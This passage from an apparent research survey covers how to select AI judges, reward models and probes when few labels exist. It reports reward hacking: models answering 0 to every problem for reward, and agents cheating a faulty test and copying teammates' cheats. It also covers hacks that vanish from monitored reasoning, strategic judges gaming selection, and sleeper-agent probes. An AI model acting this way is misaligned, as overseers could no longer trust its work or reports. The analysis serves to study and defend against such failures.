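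Some faults survived in every ensemble. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but the share was roughly 50% after training against the ensemble or against any of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length. All the members rewarded these features, so their scores did not differ on them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that, with enough members, training converges on the policy that is optimal for their average reward, including any bias they share.

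### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab, who proved that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, also calculate how much damage such an error can do. Suppose *J* judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is σ² divided by the panel's number of effective votes:

*v* = σ²(1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

As the panel grows, *v* approaches ρσ², the part of the error that the judges share. Now a developer draws *K* responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the judges are not generous or harsh overall on that prompt, the score of the chosen response exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

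√(2*v* log *K*)

The proof has four steps:

1. The overstatement cannot exceed the largest of the *K* errors, *z*₁ to *zₖ*.
2. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of all the terms exp(λ*zᵢ*).
3. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve with variance *v*, each term averages at most exp(λ²*v*/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ limits the average largest error to log *K*/λ + λ*v*/2. (Jensen's inequality justifies moving the average inside the logarithm.)
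4. Setting λ = √(2 log *K*/*v*) makes this limit as small as possible and gives the bound.

With σ² = 1 and *K* = 16, the bound is as follows:

| Panel | Variance of the average error | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Five judges, independent errors | 0.20 | **1.05** |
| Five judges, correlation 0.35 | 0.48 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.39 |

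At a correlation of 0.35, adding more judges never lowers the bound to its value for five independent judges. Drawing more responses raises the bound, though slowly. For the five correlated judges, it rises from 1.63 with 16 responses to 2.31 with 256.

These are upper limits, and typical overstatement is lower. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and *K*, and the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. They also bound the quality lost by keeping the response the panel scores highest instead of the best one drawn. This second bound is twice as high, and the simulated losses stayed below 12% of it.

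The same algebra shows that low disagreement can be misleading. If the judges are equally generous, their expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean score, is σ² − *v*. It is 0.80 for the five independent judges and 0.52 for the correlated ones, so a developer who kept the panel with less disagreement would keep the one easier to exploit. This comparison assumes that the individual judges are equally accurate, which matters because more accurate judges also disagree less.

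The bound applies when the developer draws responses from a fixed distribution. It also covers an adaptive search, but only if the errors remain as well behaved given everything the search has found. A policy that learns from the judges' scores can violate that condition, so the bound gives no guarantee for full reinforcement learning.

### Measuring shared error with two anchors

To use the bound, a developer must estimate *v* by comparing the judges with an independent measurement of quality, called an anchor. Noise in the anchor can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. In the example with *v* = 0.48, an anchor whose noise has a variance of 0.5 would give an estimate of 0.98 and raise the bound from 1.63 to 2.33, without changing how much the judges disagree.

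Afrin and Shihab correct for this with a second anchor. Let *e* be the error in the panel's average score, and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the two anchors. The developer sees only *e* − η₁ and *e* − η₂, and multiplies them:

(*e* − η₁)(*e* − η₂) = *e*² − *e*η₁ − *e*η₂ + η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms average zero, so the average product is *v*. In simulations where *v* was 0.625, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of that value at every noise level.

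The independence condition is hard to meet. If both anchors overrate long responses as the judges do, that bias cancels out of both factors, and the estimate misses the error it should detect. Afrin and Shihab therefore prefer anchors that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. When they compared two reward models from different families as anchors, the models' rank correlation was 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Independent noise around the same true quality would not normally produce a negative correlation.

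They also derived a guarantee that allows for sampling error. On maths problems, with an answer checker as one anchor and 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a typical variance estimate of 0.017. The guarantee was therefore valid but no tighter than the range of possible scores. A useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

### Audits of real reward models

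Afrin and Shihab also found that a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. When the goal was to pick the best of 32 responses, using four reward models instead of one cut overstatement by 33% for one response generator and 46% for another, but cut the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. They measured quality with another reward model, so these figures include its errors.

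A second audit used maths problems with known answers. A small language model, right 3% of the time, wrote 32 responses to each problem. At least one response was correct for 37% of the 120 test problems, and the plain average of five reward models picked a correct one for 10.0%. The best single reward model, chosen beforehand with labels, did so for 7.5%. CARE, a method designed to model shared biases, reached 9.2%, and the other rules reached at most 10.8%. None of these differed reliably from the plain average. Across all possible panels, five reward models beat one by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

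Kohli's panel of judges, by contrast, usually performed worse than its best member. The maths audit is too small to establish the opposite, but it gives a developer little reason to replace a plain average with a more complex rule.

### Reward models trained without human labels

Internal coherence maximisation uses a language model's own predictions to produce labels for a reward model. Newer methods get their training comparisons from ordinary web data. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the beginnings and continuations of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text steadily raised scores on both versions of RewardBench across several model families.

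Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models that process images in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They changed a detail in captions from the web, for example turning a red fence into a blue one, then trained a linear probe on a frozen model's activations to score the original caption above the altered one. The largest probe reached 72.4% on one benchmark of human-labelled comparisons, where GPT-4o scored 65.8%.

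Li and colleagues used human labels only to choose the layer, which gained 5.8 points over using the last layer. They made that choice on one benchmark and treated two others as the real test. Accuracy on the label-free training task would have been a poor guide to the best probe, because all 540 combinations of training settings they tried scored at least 99.5% on it. A probe that learned to reject captions of other images reached 99% in training but did worse on the benchmark than the model did before any training.

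Labelled benchmarks also hid differences between candidates. Two probes trained on different halves of the altered captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark. On another benchmark, the first probe was 6.4 points worse at judging hallucinations and 6.6 points better at judging reasoning. The same recipe produced opposite length preferences in a small and a medium-sized model, which scored 99.8% and 18.7% on a set of safety questions.

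When Li and colleagues used the probes to pick the best of 16 outputs, benchmark rank did not predict which probe helped most. For captions, none of the probes trained on altered text improved on the generator's default output. They then trained a probe on 3,462 pairs of the generator's own outputs, which automatic checkers had marked as right or wrong. This probe reduced the share of captions that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, although it scored 61.5% on the benchmark, against 66.9% and 68.2% for two earlier probes. The same kind of checker supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement, so the result does not show that the captions became more accurate in other ways. Li and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on how well it picks the best output from the developer's own policy, which requires some way to tell which outputs are best, such as an automatic checker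 or a set of labels.

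## When candidates are selected or trained to satisfy the criterion

A reward model can fail when a search finds the responses it overrates. A selection criterion can fail in the same way, with candidate overseers in place of responses. The pressure on it can come from three directions:

- The developer picks the top scorer from a large pool, which favours candidates that score well for reasons other than accuracy.
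- Training changes the candidates in whatever way raises the criterion.
- A capable candidate works out how the developer will choose and adjusts its verdicts.

### The top scorer in a pool of 100

Suppose a developer has 100 probes. Ninety-five are ordinary, and their scores on the criterion follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The other five come from training runs that optimised the criterion, and each scores 0.90. An ordinary probe can win only by scoring four standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.0000317. The chance that at least one of the 95 manages it is

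1 − (1 − 0.0000317)⁹⁵ ≈ 0.003

The developer therefore keeps a fitted probe 99.7% of the time. The calculation does not use accuracy, and a single fitted probe would have been enough.

Suppose that the ordinary probes are 75% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of five points, and the fitted ones are 60% accurate. The best ordinary probe would typically be about 87% accurate, so the expected regret from choosing a fitted probe is about 27 points. Picking a probe at random would give 74% accuracy on average.

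A large pool is much less dangerous without the fitted probes. If the criterion has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and both are normally distributed, the expected regret rises from 2.3 points with five ordinary probes to 5.0 points with 95, but the probe that the developer keeps also improves, from about 78% accurate to about 82%.

A developer who knows which probes were trained on the criterion can rank them separately. Unintended fitting is harder to notice, for example when someone revises a judge's prompt many times and keeps each change that raises its agreement with the panel. Selection in *AgentSSL* went wrong in a similar way when the score that had guided the search was also used to pick the winner. Looking for isolated high scores would help, but an excellent candidate might have one too.

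### Training on a model's own majority answer

The clearest evidence on training comes from models that solve problems, not from overseers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a maths model for agreeing with itself, which is a form of stability:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each problem.
2. The most common answer serves as the label.
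3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it does not.
4. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model votes on the next problems.

At its peak, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three held-out competition tests. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Accuracy also collapsed with one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

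A made-up example shows where the early gains come from. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 70% of the time on each of 60 problems. On another 40 it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The effect on all 100 problems would be:

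| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that match the majority | 62% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 60% |

Accuracy rises because the model stops giving its less likely answers, which were mostly wrong. It cannot rise above 60% this way, since the model's most likely answer is wrong on the other 40 problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this sharpening and argues that it underlies all rewards computed from a model's own outputs, including confidence rewards. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such method, and the timing depended more on the model's initial tendencies than on engineering choices.

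Sharpening each answer separately would leave accuracy at 60%, so it doesn't explain the fall. But the same weights produce the answers to every problem, and a model that gives the same answer to all of them earns the full reward without solving any. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that did this. In its working, the model reached the correct 68.4 grams for a problem about a sugar solution and the correct formula for one about a spinning wheel, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both and earned a reward of 1 each time.

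A developer who chose among the checkpoints by self-agreement would keep a collapsed one. On DAPO, the reward jumped just as accuracy began to fall. A judge trained this way could collapse even more simply, by marking every answer correct.

### When to stop, and what to freeze

Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop training. They held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and the checkpoint that did best on those was close to the best on the other tests. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all of them, so the labelled problems did not have to match the final task closely.

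There are also warning signs that need no labels. When the model collapsed, its reward jumped and its word probabilities moved sharply away from those of the original model. A developer could stop training at such a jump, but the damage may already have begun. A gradual rise in agreement is harder to interpret. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the majority's share of the votes on competition problems. This share rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training on correct answers, with no matching gain in accuracy. But training on correct answers requires labels, and without that comparison a developer would not know how fast a rise to expect.

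He and colleagues designed their "Model Collapse Step," which measures the time to collapse, to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning, not to decide when to stop training. It can help a developer choose which model to train.

Other remedies change the reward. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results, and trained on those fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached comparable accuracy. A model cannot change stored labels by changing its answers, and because the labels differ between problems, giving the same answer every time no longer earns a high reward. The trained model can still learn the original model's mistakes.

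They also trained on only the third of DAPO problems where the majority answer had the largest share, which can be selected without labels. This delayed the collapse considerably. Very small data sets seem to prevent it. When the model trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem and then has nothing more to learn from the reward. He and colleagues also found that small data sets avoided collapse, even when the model initially preferred a wrong answer to every problem.

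*Co-rewarding* (2025) also requires answers to agree across rephrased versions of a question. In experiments, this kept the vote's accuracy stable where plain majority voting declined sharply. The improvement isn't guaranteed, because a model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every rephrasing. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) instead takes the reward from a model in another family. That stops the model from rewarding its own habits, but Kohli's panel suggests that the other family may share many of its errors.

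*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free rewards work as unsettled. But the collapse on DAPO shows that a criterion can be useful as a reward for hundreds of steps and still be useless for picking the final checkpoint.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A model can also learn to satisfy an overseer's check while the behaviour behind it gets worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report:

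| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who counted suspicious terms would have concluded that the model was improving. But if the signs in the solutions give a fair count of the hacks, the total rose from 100 to 126, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A judge can likewise appear to improve if it learns to avoid contradictions by making consistent errors.

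In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and did not yield a production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### Judges that share one error

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, tested how much bad behaviour by judges an agreement criterion can withstand. Their system ranks language models for a particular task without labels, and weights each judge by how well its scores agree with those of the rest of the panel. They started with four judges and compared the panel's scores with automatic measures of how closely each response matched a reference text:

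| Panel | Correlation, simple average | Correlation, weighted by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary judges | 0.238 | 0.246 |
| The same four and three broken ones | 0.126 | 0.228 |
| The same four and six that score at random | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Of the three broken judges, one gave random scores, one always gave the same score, and one tended to score better responses lower. Weighting by agreement almost eliminated their influence. The gain on the original panel was tiny, and the best single judge had a higher correlation, 0.31, though identifying that judge required the reference texts.

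The result reversed when the bad judges shared a systematic error. Five such judges outvoted four good ones, so the method gave the bad judges all the weight and inverted the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that the method fails only when bad judges outnumber good ones, and recommend using judges from different companies to prevent this.

When good judges agree only weakly, a smaller group of bad judges can be enough to mislead selection by average agreement. Suppose four good judges correlate at 0.15 with one another, and two bad judges always give identical scores that are unrelated to the good judges' scores. Each good judge's average correlation with the other five is 3 × 0.15 / 5 = 0.09, while each bad judge's is 1 / 5 = 0.20. A developer who kept the judge with the highest average would keep a bad one, even though the good judges outnumber the bad two to one. In the panel with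 three broken judges, the competent judges' average agreement was only 0.07 to 0.18.

### Candidates that know the criterion

The experimenters in *CoEval* built the shared error into the bad judges, which did not plan it themselves. A capable judge that knew it would be chosen by agreement could deliberately give the verdict it expected from the other judges instead of the one it believed. Label-free criteria are especially exposed to this because, unlike ordinary tests, they have no answer key to keep from the candidate, which may be able to compute or predict its own score as well as the developer can.

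Strategic behaviour also differs from the effects of training. A fitted probe has a training history that the developer can inspect, but a strategic judge may need no special training. It could also give accurate verdicts while the developer compares candidates and different ones afterwards. Correct labels on the comparison items would not reveal this, because the judge would get those items right.

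Some evidence suggests that knowing how a check works changes what models do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to cheat the test could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) did. The agents were writing code, not judging it, but they learned little from the added sentence except the criterion.

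Vaid's other experiments suggest that contact between candidates can create shared errors. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of agents cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

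Copying between agents could make an agreement criterion much less reliable. If two isolated agents each cheat independently 7% of the time, both cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent sees the first one's work and copies its cheating 94% of the time, both cheat in at least 6.6% of cases. A developer who measured their independence before the second agent could see the first one's work would greatly underestimate how often both cheat.

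Judges may be less susceptible than Vaid's agents. An agent that saw a cheat got working code as well as an example to follow, and seeing another judge's yes-or-no verdict offers no comparable help. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Susceptibility also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, keeping judges from seeing one another's verdicts is an easy precaution. If a panel discusses each item before voting, its agreement rate is much less informative to the developer.

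### Defending the criterion

Vaid's experiment with the added sentence supports keeping the criterion secret. But secrecy is hard to maintain because most label-free criteria come from a few published families that a capable model could guess. Each round of selection also reveals something about what the developer rewards.

Rotation limits what a candidate gains from fitting one criterion. In the earlier example of 100 probes, suppose the developer draws one of five unrelated criteria at random after training. If all five fitted probes optimised the same criterion, one of them wins almost every time that criterion is drawn. When another criterion is drawn, they have no advantage over the other probes, and the chance that one of the five wins is 5%. The overall chance that a fitted probe wins therefore falls from 99.7% to about 24%. If each had optimised a different one of the five criteria,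 a fitted probe would again win nearly every time.

Real criteria are also usually related. For example, a probe trained on the CCS loss would probably do well on a separate test of whether it contradicts itself. A developer can more cautiously use a secret criterion to check the public one. If a probe scores 0.90 on the public criterion it was trained on but an ordinary 0.70 on the secret one, it has probably learned the public criterion more than the task. This comparison requires no labels, but it would miss a shared error that satisfies both criteria.

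Keeping the criterion out of training has better experimental support, from the stored labels that stabilised the maths model and from Google's comparison run. However, a developer who does this gives up the early gains that Shafayat and colleagues obtained. The approach also requires care in discarding runs. If a developer trains twenty probes without the criterion, discards the nineteen that score worst on it, and repeats the process with variations on the survivor, the criterion still shapes the probes.

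Another approach is incentive-compatible scoring, under which a candidate maximises its expected score by reporting honestly. The peer-prediction theorems provide a guarantee of this kind, but they allow other equilibria and do not cover collusion. Using such scores to pick a winner creates a further problem, because the candidate with the highest expected score may not be the most likely to come first.

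Suppose eleven judges all believe that an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the developer will keep the judge with the smallest squared error on that answer. An honest report of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, while a report of 1 has 0.40, so honesty gives the better expected score. But if all eleven are honest, they tie, and each has a 9% chance of being chosen. If one reports 1 instead, its chance rises to 60%, because it wins whenever the answer is right. When judges are tested on many answers, exaggerating this much lowers a judge's chance of being chosen, but exaggerating slightly can still raise it. Choosing judges at random, with better scores giving proportionally better odds, could restore the incentive to be honest, but the developer would sometimes keep a worse judge.

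## Adding a few labels, or labels from easier tasks

Suppose two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on 10% of items. Only labels on those disputed items can show which judge is more accurate, so a developer with a small budget should label those first. If one judge is right on 60% of them, it is 2 percentage points more accurate overall.

A standard significance test can tell a 60/40 split from an even one. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it needs

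*n* = ((1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24) / 0.1)² ≈ 194 labels

A random sample would have to contain about 1,940 items to include that many disputes. Choosing takes fewer labels than proving a difference, because the developer can simply keep the judge that wins more of the labelled disputes:

| Disputed items labelled | Chance of keeping the better judge | Expected regret | Random labels needed for as many disputes |
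|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 0.6 points | 50 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.3 points | 250 |
| 65 | 95% | 0.1 points | 650 |

The saving shrinks as the pool of candidates grows, because at least two of them disagree on more of the items. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 MNLI items, so skipping those would have saved only about a third of the labels.

The developer also needs labels on some items where the judges agree, because disputed items alone don't show whether either judge is good enough to use. If 10% of the agreed verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain no mistakes only 4% of the time, so finding none in 30 is fairly good evidence that the shared error rate is below 10%.

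Labels can also show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Zhu found that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer but rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might help more than replacing the judge.

### Letting an algorithm pick the items

Some disputes are more informative than others when there are many candidates. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*, introduce LLM Selector, which decides what to label next. Its candidates are language models that answer queries, not overseers, but the method needs only a way to compare each candidate's output with a baseline's:

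1. Give every candidate the same probability of being the best.
2. For each unlabelled query, predict which candidates would beat the baseline. The predictions come from simple word-sequence models, which favour responses phrased like the other candidates' responses.
3. Label the query that should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
4. Raise the probability of candidates that beat the baseline on that query and lower the probability of those that lost.
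5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the candidate with the highest win rate on the labelled queries.

Here the developer uses agreement between candidates to plan the labelling. If that agreement is misleading, the developer wastes some labels but still uses the labels to choose the winner.

To find the top model every time, LLM Selector needed 40% to 58% fewer labelled queries than the best rival method on three of six benchmarks, and about as many on the other three. To find a model within one percentage point of the best win rate, it needed between 60% fewer and 7% more. The best rival differed between benchmarks, so the reduction might have been larger compared with a single rival chosen in advance.

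The "labels" in these experiments came from GPT-4 and, for images, the model Prometheus-Vision. The reduction in labels therefore shows how quickly the method finds the model that those judges prefer. Labelling each query also meant comparing every candidate with the baseline. On a benchmark with 53 models, that is about fifty comparisons per query, which would be expensive with human annotators.

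Using a model's verdicts as labels is especially risky when the candidates are judges, because the judges may share that model's errors. Afrin and Shihab's correction with two anchors works only if the anchors' errors are independent of the judges'. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to estimate the dependence instead of assuming independence, but no real panel has yet passed the preliminary test that the method requires.

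### When a few labels barely beat chance

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well they could choose a prompt using five labelled examples. The model had to complete 41 kinds of facts, such as a person's birthplace, and each kind had about twelve candidate prompts. In one method, they held out each example in turn, put the other four in the prompt, and measured the probability that the model gave to the held-out answer.

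For GPT-3, the largest model tested, prompt selection found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. Across nine models, selection closed only 20% to 40% of the accuracy gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most of the smaller models, the selected prompt beat the average prompt about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

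Choosing training settings was no easier. With 32 labelled examples per task, the selected settings averaged 73.0 or 73.4 on a set of language tasks, depending on the selection method. Both scores were below the 73.9 average for settings chosen at random, and the best settings averaged 77.2.

Developers now have some advantages that Perez and colleagues lacked. Perez and colleagues needed their labelled examples both to show the model what to do and to test the prompt. Current judges can usually follow written instructions, so developers can use every label for testing. Methods for using unlabelled data alongside labels have also improved. One from Shanmugam and colleagues cut the error in estimated accuracy by a factor of 2.4 relative to the next best method. For choosing weak supervisors, Li and Cai's bound shows that 100 labels can be enough under strong assumptions.

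Five random labels are still unreliable. If two judges disagree on 10% of items, there is a 59% chance that five random items include none they disagree on. Shanmugam and colleagues also measured errors in estimated accuracy, not selection regret, and they assume the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution.

### How many labels a judge can replace

A developer could have a trusted judge grade thousands of items and use a few correct labels to remove the judge's bias, instead of buying more labels. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge marks 80% of a model's 10,000 unlabelled answers as right. On 100 labelled answers, it marks 82 as right when only 74 are. The judge overestimates accuracy by 8 points on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 72%.

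Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can save. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the correct ones, *n* labels with the judge's help are worth at most

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels without it, however many items the judge grades. If the judge is right about the model's answers no more often than the model is right about the questions, ρ² is at most ½. The judge can then at most double the value of each label.

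Let *b* be the model's accuracy, and suppose the judge's accuracy is at least one half and at most *b*.

1. Whether an answer is right varies from answer to answer, with variance *b*(1 − *b*).
2. The judge sorts the answers into those it passes and those it fails. If a share *r* of a group is right, the variance left within that group is *r*(1 − *r*), which is at least half of the smaller of *r* and 1 − *r*.
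3. The smaller of *r* and 1 − *r* is the error rate from guessing the more common outcome in the group. With a judge this weak, no such guess does better overall than assuming that every answer is right, which has an error rate of 1 − *b*.
4. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2, or a share 1/(2*b*) of the original. Each label is worth at most 2*b* labels, which is never more than two.

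For a model that is 80% accurate, the factor is at most 1.6. If an 80% accurate judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, the factor is 1.36, so 100 labels used with the judge would be as useful as 136 without it. A judge that passes 80% of answers at random would show no bias on average but add no information.

The same limit applies when a developer uses a trusted overseer to test a new one that may be better. Without correct labels, ranking candidates by their agreement with the trusted overseer can even reverse their order. Suppose the trusted overseer is wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no items. One candidate corrects 5 of those mistakes and another corrects 10, and neither makes new ones. The first agrees with the trusted overseer 95% of the time and the second 90%, so choosing by agreement selects the first, though it is less accurate.

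In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two with yes-or-no grading, except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped slightly. Dorner and colleagues note that the factor can be larger where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four.

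The tenfold saving from labelling disputed items doesn't conflict with this theorem, which covers unbiased estimates of one model's score from randomly sampled labels. A developer may also accept some bias and stronger assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) bases its estimate partly on the rates at which the judge passes good answers and bad ones.

### Giving the judge the correct answer

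A developer who knows the correct answer to a question can show it to the judge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that included 160 written by experts. It compared judges given no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or a correct one written by a person.

Without a reference answer, the judges agreed with human annotators much less on questions the judges could not answer themselves. A good overall agreement rate could hide this weakness. Giving the judges a correct human-written reference largely fixed it, and a small judge given good references did better than GPT-4o given model-written ones.

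Other studies also suggest that references help AI judges. In *RAVEL* (2026), removing the reference from a judge of complete pieces of writing cut its agreement with human preferences from 92% to 56%. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model that saw the reference answers matched human correctness labels 97.5% of the time. A detailed scoring guide can help too. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), adding one raised a judge's correlation with expert scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still overrated AI-written work.

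A judge can use one reference answer to grade any number of responses to the same question. A developer could therefore have a judge with references label responses, then use those labels to choose among judges that will have to work without references.

Even a 2.5% error rate in such labels could change which judge looks better, though. If all those errors fell on the 10% of items the judges dispute, a quarter of the labels that help choose between them would be wrong. If every error also favoured the worse judge, a true 60/40 split for the better judge would look like 35/65. People should therefore check some of the disputed items themselves.

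### Labels from easier tasks

When nobody can label the real task, a developer can choose a judge by testing the candidates on an easier version that can be labeled. This assumes that the candidate that does best on easy items will also do best on hard ones.

The best-known evidence is about training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that language models trained or prompted with easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as those given hard ones. This shows that easy labels can produce a good candidate, but not that they can identify the best of several.

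Later results are less consistent. Canavan and colleagues' easy-task probe did much better on one model than on the other, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust scores did not generalize well to new task formats. The closest evidence on choosing among overseers comes from research on disentangled representations, where settings chosen using labels from one data set did only slightly better than randomly chosen settings on another.

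Easy items also tend to produce few disputes. If two judges are each 98% accurate on them, they can disagree on at most 4%. A developer should compare the disagreement rates on the easy and hard items, which can be measured without labels. If the judges disagree on 3% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, their differences on the hard task may hardly show up on the easy one.

Labels on easy items cannot distinguish candidates that disagree only on items people cannot check, however often they disagree there. For example, one judge might report what is true, while another might predict what a person would conclude. Both would give the same verdicts on items easy enough for people to label correctly.

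### Labels from a familiar distribution

Sometimes the task stays the same but the data change, as when a judge that developers tested on one company's customer queries has to grade another's. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to check whether test results carry over. It builds on an earlier finding that, for many kinds of change, neural networks' accuracies on the new data lie close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the old data. (The plot first converts each percentage into the corresponding point on a bell curve.)

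Baek and colleagues found that when this holds, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can measure agreement on the new data without labels, fit the line, and use it to predict accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old data. For example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, a judge that was 90% accurate on the old data would be about 77% accurate on the new data, and one that was 85% accurate would fall to about 70%.

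Any rising line keeps the candidates in the same order, so the developer would still choose the judge that did best on the old data. Agreement rates mainly help the developer decide whether to trust that choice, because if they don't lie close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either.

The method assumes that the candidates' agreement rises and falls with their accuracy. It fails if the new data cause all of them to make the same new mistake, because accuracy then falls while agreement stays high. Baek and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the evidence to fine-tuned language models, but reports that copies of one model reliably showed the pattern only when their final layers started from different random weights. Five candidates made by giving one judge different prompts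 would lack that source of variety.

### Test models with planted faults

A developer can also obtain labels by training a model to misbehave under known conditions. The developer then knows which outputs are faulty and can see which overseer catches them. This is especially useful for rare failures. If one command sequence in a hundred is malicious, finding 300 malicious ones by random sampling would take about 30,000 labels, but a test model can produce 300 on demand.

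*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested probes on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested probes on models with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. The probes detected when the models were about to behave harmfully with an AUROC above 0.99.

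Choosing an overseer this way assumes that the one that catches planted faults best will also catch natural ones best. These experiments show that probes can detect planted faults, but they don't test that assumption. Training a model to respond to a trigger may make the fault unusually easy to detect in its activations, so a probe could do very well on the test and still miss a fault that arose gradually in ordinary training. A developer can plant faults in several ways and check whether the same overseer ranks first each time. If the ranking changes with the planting method, it is unlikely to predict which overseer will catch natural faults best.

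### Questions with several defensible answers

Labels can mislead even when careful people supply them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies questions such as whether a comment is toxic, where a rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Developers usually make raters pick one answer, then keep the judge that agrees most often with the raters' most common answer.

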